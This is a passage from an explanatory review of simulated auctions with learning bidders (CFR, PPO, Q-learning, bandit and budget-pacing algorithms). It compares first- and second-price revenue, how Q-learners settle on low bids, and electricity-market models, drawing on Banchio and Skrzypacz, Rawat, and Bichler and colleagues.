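Adding a third bidder and a fifth licence of one type increased the games to between 8,000 and 40,000 information states. Each run now lasted eight hours, and the researchers allowed up to an hour to compute NashConv.

| | CFR | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a computed NashConv | 46 of 100 | 37 of 50 |
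| Result | zero in 36 runs, at most 0.03 in the rest | above 3 in almost all, above 10 in most |

PPO used settings tuned for two bidders, and d'Eon and colleagues suspect that it needed new ones. The CFR results are also incomplete, because more than half of the runs were not checked. Still, this is the clearest failure of PPO in an auction with ordinary payoffs, and the games were small enough for tabular methods.

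The researchers used the trained bidders to compare two ways of handling simultaneous requests to give up licences. The auctioneer can process one bidder's whole request before the next, or process the licences one at a time in random order. With two bidders who each had at least three possible sets of values, the licence-by-licence rule could lead to longer auctions with more revenue and less total value for bidders and seller. In simulations with the simple bidders, the bidder-by-bidder rule raised more revenue. It also raised more revenue under CFR's strategies with three bidders, so the revenue result from the smaller game would not have carried over to the larger one. Real spectrum auctions can have dozens of bidders, and *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025) says that learning-based equilibrium models still can't handle them at a realistic size.

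## Simulations of repeated auctions and applied markets

When the same two bidders meet hundreds of thousands of times, some learning algorithms settle on bids far below the competitive level. The best-known example uses Q-learning, which, unlike REINFORCE and PPO, is not a policy-gradient method. Changing the algorithm, or even just its starting values, often raises bids to equilibrium.

### Low first-price bids from Q-learning

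Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two bidders who each value every object at exactly 1. The bidders choose from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95, and a random draw breaks ties. If they met only once, competition would push both bids to 0.95 in either format. (In the first-price auction, both bidding 0.90 is also an equilibrium.)

A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(b) of how much it will earn in the long run if it bids b now. It normally makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. After each auction it updates the estimate for the bid it made:

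Q(b) ← (1 − α) · Q(b) + α · (payoff + γ · max Q).

Here max Q is the Q-learner's highest estimate, α is the learning rate (0.05) and γ is the discount factor (0.99), which sets how much future payoffs count. A policy-gradient bidder shifts its bids gradually, but a Q-learner can jump to a very different bid as soon as that bid's estimate becomes the highest.

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. The average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price auction and 0.24 in the first-price auction. The second-price runs all ended at the competitive bids. The first-price runs ended at many different levels, but the two bidders always matched each other's bids.

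These low bids are far from an equilibrium of the single auction. If both bidders bid 0.25, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.375. A bidder that switched to 0.30 would win every auction and earn 0.70, so its utility loss at 0.25 is 0.325, or 87% of its current payoff. Threats don't sustain the low bids, because the bidders have no memory of past auctions except through their estimates and so cannot learn a rule such as "bid high if the rival did so last time".

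### Why bids rise and then fall again

Banchio and Skrzypacz propose that first-price bidders get stuck in a cycle. Suppose both bid 0.25 until one discovers that 0.30 wins every time. The other earns nothing, so it tries different bids and may also arrive at 0.30. Each then wins half the time again, but for an average payoff of only 0.35. Both still have a higher payoff estimate for 0.25 from when they shared the wins at that price, so they eventually try it again. If they return to it at about the same time, they resume bidding low.

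In a second-price auction, a bidder that moves above its rival's bid of 0.25 pays 0.25 whether it bids 0.30 or 0.70, so it has no reason to lower its bid from 0.70 to 0.30. The rival then has to bid above 0.70 to win. In a first-price auction, the higher bidder saves money by lowering its bid to just above its rival's, so the two bids tend to meet again at a lower level than in a second-price auction.

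Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against three others:

- The second-price auction might be easier because bidding one's value is best against any rival. But in auctions where the winner pays a mixture of the two bids, no such dominant strategy exists, and bidders still often reached the competitive outcome. They did so more often as the rival's bid gained weight in the price.
- Profitable deviations might be harder to find in the first-price auction, where fewer bids improve on a shared low one. Restricting experiments to adjacent bids removed this difference but barely changed the results.
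- Second-price bidders might simply never discover low bids. When both formats started at 0.40, second-price bids returned to the competitive level and first-price bids stayed low.

In a further test, the bidders were programmed to favour lower bids whose estimates were close to the best estimate. Bids ended below the competitive level in both formats. This shows that such a preference can produce low bids in a second-price auction, but not that it fully explains the original difference.

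In a run of 100 million auctions with a constant 0.1% chance of a random bid, the first-price bidders never settled but kept moving among several low levels. So the low bids were also not just a result of bidders stopping experimenting too early.

### Information about rival bids

The cycle depends on outdated estimates, so more information should weaken it. When Google moved its display-advertising auctions to first-price rules in 2019, it also began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their bidders equivalent information, which let the bidders calculate what each of the 19 bids would have earned and update every estimate after every auction. Bids rose to typically 0.90, almost the competitive level. A bidder whose rival bids 0.30 can now calculate that 0.25 would have earned nothing, so it has no reason to return to that bid.

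A larger set of experiments does not confirm this effect. Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, also gave Q-learners a fixed value of 1, but varied ten settings together, including the auction format, the number of bidders and the learning rule. Rawat used two levels per setting and 1,024 runs of 100,000 auctions to estimate the effect of each setting averaged over the others. As the paper's tables code the two rules, bidders that updated only the bid they made generated about 0.07 more revenue than those that updated every bid, or 9% of the mean. In first-price auctions the difference was about 0.035, still in the opposite direction from Banchio and Skrzypacz's result. Rawat does not look for mechanisms, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

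The two studies' results also differ on auction format. Rawat's average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price ones, not a statistically significant difference. This is partly because Rawat averages over very different learners. The fitted model implies that first-price auctions earned about 0.05 more than second-price ones when bidders ignored the future (γ = 0) and about 0.04 less when γ was 0.95.

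Even so, the largest effects for the combination most like Banchio and Skrzypacz's (two bidders, a high discount factor, and updates only to the bid made) add up to a first-price shortfall of only about 0.02, compared with their 0.71. Differences in exploration could explain some of this gap. Rawat's bidders start by bidding entirely at random and explore less and less over the first 90% of the run. Banchio and Skrzypacz's baseline bidders start with a 2.5% chance of a random bid, which shrinks so fast that each makes only about 125 random bids in a million auctions.

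### Starting estimates and the choice of algorithm

Most of the early experimentation in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations comes from "optimistic" starting estimates, which are higher than any payoff the bidder could get. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2024) reproduced the low bids by starting every estimate at 100. A lost auction then lowers the estimate for that bid by only 0.05, so a bidder tries all 19 bids many times before it settles.

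The low bids depended on this choice. With a constant exploration rate and all other settings the same, bidders whose estimates started at 100 cycled and often returned to low bids, while those whose estimates started at zero reached equilibrium. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.25 also brought bids closer to equilibrium, even with optimistic starting estimates. Giving the two Q-learners different settings did too. Each result comes from 100 runs of 500,000 auctions.

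Bichler and colleagues also replaced Q-learning with Exp3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs (a "bandit" problem). Exp3 keeps a probability for each bid. After each auction, it divides the payoff by the probability of the bid it made and increases that bid's weight accordingly. Exp3 resembles REINFORCE more than Q-learning does, because Exp3 and REINFORCE both adjust bid probabilities directly from the payoffs of sampled bids.

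Two Exp3 bidders quickly reached equilibrium. A Q-learner facing an Exp3 bidder also reached equilibrium, but more slowly. Most other pairings of bandit algorithms reached it too. The exceptions involved some Q-learners paired with UCB1, which favours bids it has tried less often, or with ε-greedy, which mixes the best-looking bid with random ones. Repeated first-price auctions therefore do not generally lead to low bids, although a market in which every bidder uses the same Q-learning software could still produce them.

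None of these studies ran REINFORCE or PPO in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auction. The theorem by Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin on bidders with known values suggests that exact gradient learners would produce average revenue of at least 0.90 there, since it guarantees an average within two bid steps of the second-highest value. The theorem doesn't cover REINFORCE, which uses noisy estimates of the gradient, but the low Q-learning bids are not evidence that policy gradients would fail in the same way.

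### Fixed and redrawn values

When values are fixed, a bidder that finds a winning bid can use it again in the next round. In most of the policy-gradient experiments, the simulator draws new values each round, so bidders have to learn a whole bid function. Bichler and colleagues tested Exp3 under these conditions with three bidders and 21 possible values, using a separate copy of the algorithm for each value. After ten million auctions, the bidders' behaviour closely matched the Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

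Rawat found lower revenue in first-price auctions when values varied, both with Q-learning and with two bandit algorithms, LinUCB and Thompson sampling. LinUCB predicts each bid's payoff from the bidder's signal and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Thompson sampling draws a payoff for each bid from its current estimate of the payoff distribution and picks the bid with the highest draw. The table also includes two budget-pacing algorithms, which adjust bids to control spending.

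| Algorithm | Values | First-price revenue relative to second-price | Effect of four bidders instead of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | fixed | +0.8% (not significant) | +21% |
| Q-learning | redrawn | −11.0% | +24% |
| LinUCB | redrawn | −19.0% | +57% |
| Thompson sampling | redrawn | −8.7% | +21% |
| Multiplicative pacing | redrawn | +9.0% | +54% |
| Proportional-integral pacing | redrawn | +28.7% | +37% |

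The last column gives the change in revenue as a share of the mean. In the three auctions with redrawn values and no budgets, equilibrium bidding would produce equal revenue in both formats, so the negative figures show that the learners were not in equilibrium, but not that they had learned to keep prices down. Rawat's runs were a hundredth as long as Bichler and colleagues' runs with redrawn values, so some bidders may not have finished learning. For the redrawn-value Q-learners, the difference between the formats was significant over the last 1,000 auctions but not over the whole run.

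The first two rows also don't isolate the effect of redrawing values. The Q-learners with redrawn values always had a discount factor of 0.95 and updated only their estimate for the bid they made, but only a quarter of the runs with fixed values combined those two settings. A clean test would change only how the simulator draws values.

Rawat concludes that market conditions matter much more than the tuning of the algorithms. The number of bidders had the strongest influence on revenue in all four experiments without budgets, but tuning sometimes mattered too. With fixed values, raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.95 reduced revenue by about 11% of the mean, roughly half the size of the effect of doubling the number of bidders.

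### Memory of the last auction

Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms used their memory of past prices to punish rivals, but Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders reached low bids without remembering past auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that publishing the winning bid, which raised revenue in their simulations, might backfire if bidders could remember it and use it to coordinate.

Rawat gave some of the Q-learners a memory of the previous winning bid. With fixed values, this raised revenue by about 0.036, or 4% of the mean. With redrawn values, it lowered revenue by about 0.10, or 22%. Either coordination or slower learning could explain the fall. A bidder that distinguishes among eleven previous winning bids must learn up to eleven times as many estimates from the same number of auctions. A researcher could separate the two explanations by forcing one trained bidder to bid higher in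 a single auction and checking whether its rival retaliates.

### Bidders that control spending

The pacing algorithms reverse the ranking of the two formats because they solve a different problem. A pacing bidder doesn't estimate the profit from each bid. It multiplies its value by a common factor, and lowers that factor when it is spending its budget too fast. In Rawat's multiplicative version, one type of bidder bids v/μ and updates μ after each auction by

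μ ← μ · exp((payment − target spending) / √T),

where T is the number of auctions the budget has to cover. With 1,000 auctions, paying 1 more than the target raises μ by about 3%, which reduces later bids by the same proportion. The proportional-integral version instead adjusts its bids according to how far total spending is ahead of or behind schedule.

Such a bidder has no direct reason to lower its bids in a first-price auction. As long as it stays within its budget, it can keep paying its own high bid even when a lower one would have won. Accordingly, under proportional-integral control, the revenue advantage of the first-price format was about 1,700 per period of 1,000 auctions when budgets were loose but only about 130 when they were tight. Mean revenue was about 3,650. Tight budgets limit revenue in either format.

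### PPO and REINFORCE against Q-learning

*Artificial Intelligence for Multi-Unit Auction design* (Khezr and Taylor, 2024) compares six algorithms, including PPO, REINFORCE and Q-learning. Its auctions sell four, six or eight identical units to six bidders who each want two. In the discriminatory format, winners pay their own bids. In the generalised second-price format, winners pay, for each winning bid, the next-highest bid from another bidder. In the uniform-price format, all winners pay the highest losing bid for each unit.

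Each algorithm first trained for 100,000 auctions against opponents that bid at random. The six algorithms then competed with one another for 100,000 more. PPO earned the most in all nine combinations of format and supply, and REINFORCE beat Q-learning in six of them. The table gives total payoffs in thousands.

| Units | Format | PPO | REINFORCE | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Discriminatory | 253 | 141 | 138 |
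| 4 | Generalised second-price | 225 | 134 | 155 |
| 4 | Uniform-price | 209 | 193 | 119 |
| 8 | Discriminatory | 691 | 357 | 416 |
| 8 | Generalised second-price | 712 | 262 | 451 |
| 8 | Uniform-price | 725 | 532 | 389 |

High payoffs against weaker rivals don't show that PPO is close to equilibrium, and Khezr and Taylor did not measure utility loss. They used default settings for every algorithm, which may suit some better than others. Their reward also differs from profit. A losing bid scores −0.01, while under their formula a winning bid that exactly breaks even scores −1, so the bidders had an extra reason to bid below their values.

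The experiment shows more clearly how much revenue depends on the mix of algorithms. When Khezr and Taylor repeated it with PPO for all six bidders, average revenue per auction changed.

| Units | Format | Six different algorithms | Six PPO bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Discriminatory | 17.4 | 13.7 |
| 4 | Generalised second-price | 17.2 | 19.9 |
| 4 | Uniform-price | 16.8 | 18.5 |
| 8 | Discriminatory | 14.0 | 12.8 |
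| 8 | Generalised second-price | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| 8 | Uniform-price | 6.4 | 16.0 |

With eight units, the discriminatory auction went from the highest revenue to the lowest, so a seller who chose a format based on the mixed simulation would have chosen the wrong one for a market of PPO bidders. These auctions test how well the algorithms learn to bid when values change in every auction, but they don't test tacit coordination, because each auction is a separate episode and the bidders keep no memory of earlier ones.

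### Independent PPO as a model of a market

Some applied researchers use learning agents to forecast how a market would respond to new rules. *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (December 2025) models the companies in a stylised Italian electricity market as 16 agents trained with independent PPO. Eight are incumbents that can invest in every technology, seven are entrants with one technology each, and one operates hydroelectric reservoirs. The agents decide how much capacity to build and what to bid in auctions for long-term contracts. They don't learn to bid in the daily electricity market, where the model sets every offer at marginal cost.

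No one has solved this game, and the study did not calculate how much an agent could gain from a best response. It acknowledges that independent PPO may not reach a Nash equilibrium and cannot choose among several. To find reliable settings, the researchers ran 58 training tests of up to 25 hours each and judged them by four indirect signs of competition:

- total profit, which should be positive but low;
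- the profit still available to an additional plant, as a measure of distance from market equilibrium;
- how evenly the agents share capacity;
- how well agents from one run perform against agents from other runs.

The second measure partly checks for profitable deviations, since a large remaining profit would mean that someone could gain by building more. But it does not test whether an agent could gain by withholding investment or by changing its contract bids in several years at once.

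Larger batches of data gave better results on these measures, while a looser PPO clip and smaller batches led to higher total profits. If researchers choose settings or accept training runs because profits are low, those runs can't provide independent evidence that the market would be competitive. This is less of a problem when comparing policies, provided that training errors affect each policy similarly.

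In some earlier electricity simulations summarised in the study, policy-gradient bidders reached a known equilibrium in simple markets, in one case after an extensive search for good settings. In another simulation, raising the discount factor increased the bidders' profits and moved them away from the equilibrium. The discount factor has a similar effect on Q-learners.

### Bidding systems in real markets

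According to Rawat, the main bidding systems on large advertising platforms use budget pacing, which none of the PPO or REINFORCE experiments model. Rawat also cites field studies that found margins 9% to 28% higher after German petrol stations adopted algorithmic pricing, and prices about 10% higher among large online retailers with pricing algorithms. This evidence is indirect, because those firms set prices rather than bids and the figures don't show which learning method, if any, caused the increases.

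In advertising auctions, outsiders cannot see what an impression is worth to each bidder, so they cannot calculate utility loss from the bids alone. Bichler and colleagues report that some exchanges lost revenue after switching from second-price to first-price auctions. Tacit coordination could explain the loss, but so could the bidders' goals. Advertisers often hire specialised firms to bid for them and judge those firms by return on investment, (v − p)/p, where v is the impression's value and p is the price paid, rather than by total profit.

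A bidder with this goal still does best to bid its value in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction, it bids much less than a profit-maximiser, because a low price raises the return twice, through a larger profit and a smaller outlay. For two bidders with uniform values and a minimum bid of 0.05, Bichler and colleagues derive the equilibrium bid

v / (1 + log(v/0.05)).

At a value of 0.8, a bidder maximising return on investment bids 0.21 in the first-price auction, compared with 0.40 for a profit-maximiser. The formula implies that the seller's expected revenue is about 0.18 in the first-price auction and 0.34 in the second-price auction. First-price revenue is therefore about 45% lower, even though every bidder plays an equilibrium strategy. The difference shrinks as the number of bidders grows. When Bichler and colleagues trained three Exp3 bidders to maximise return on investment,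 the seller's average revenue matched the equilibrium prediction in both formats.
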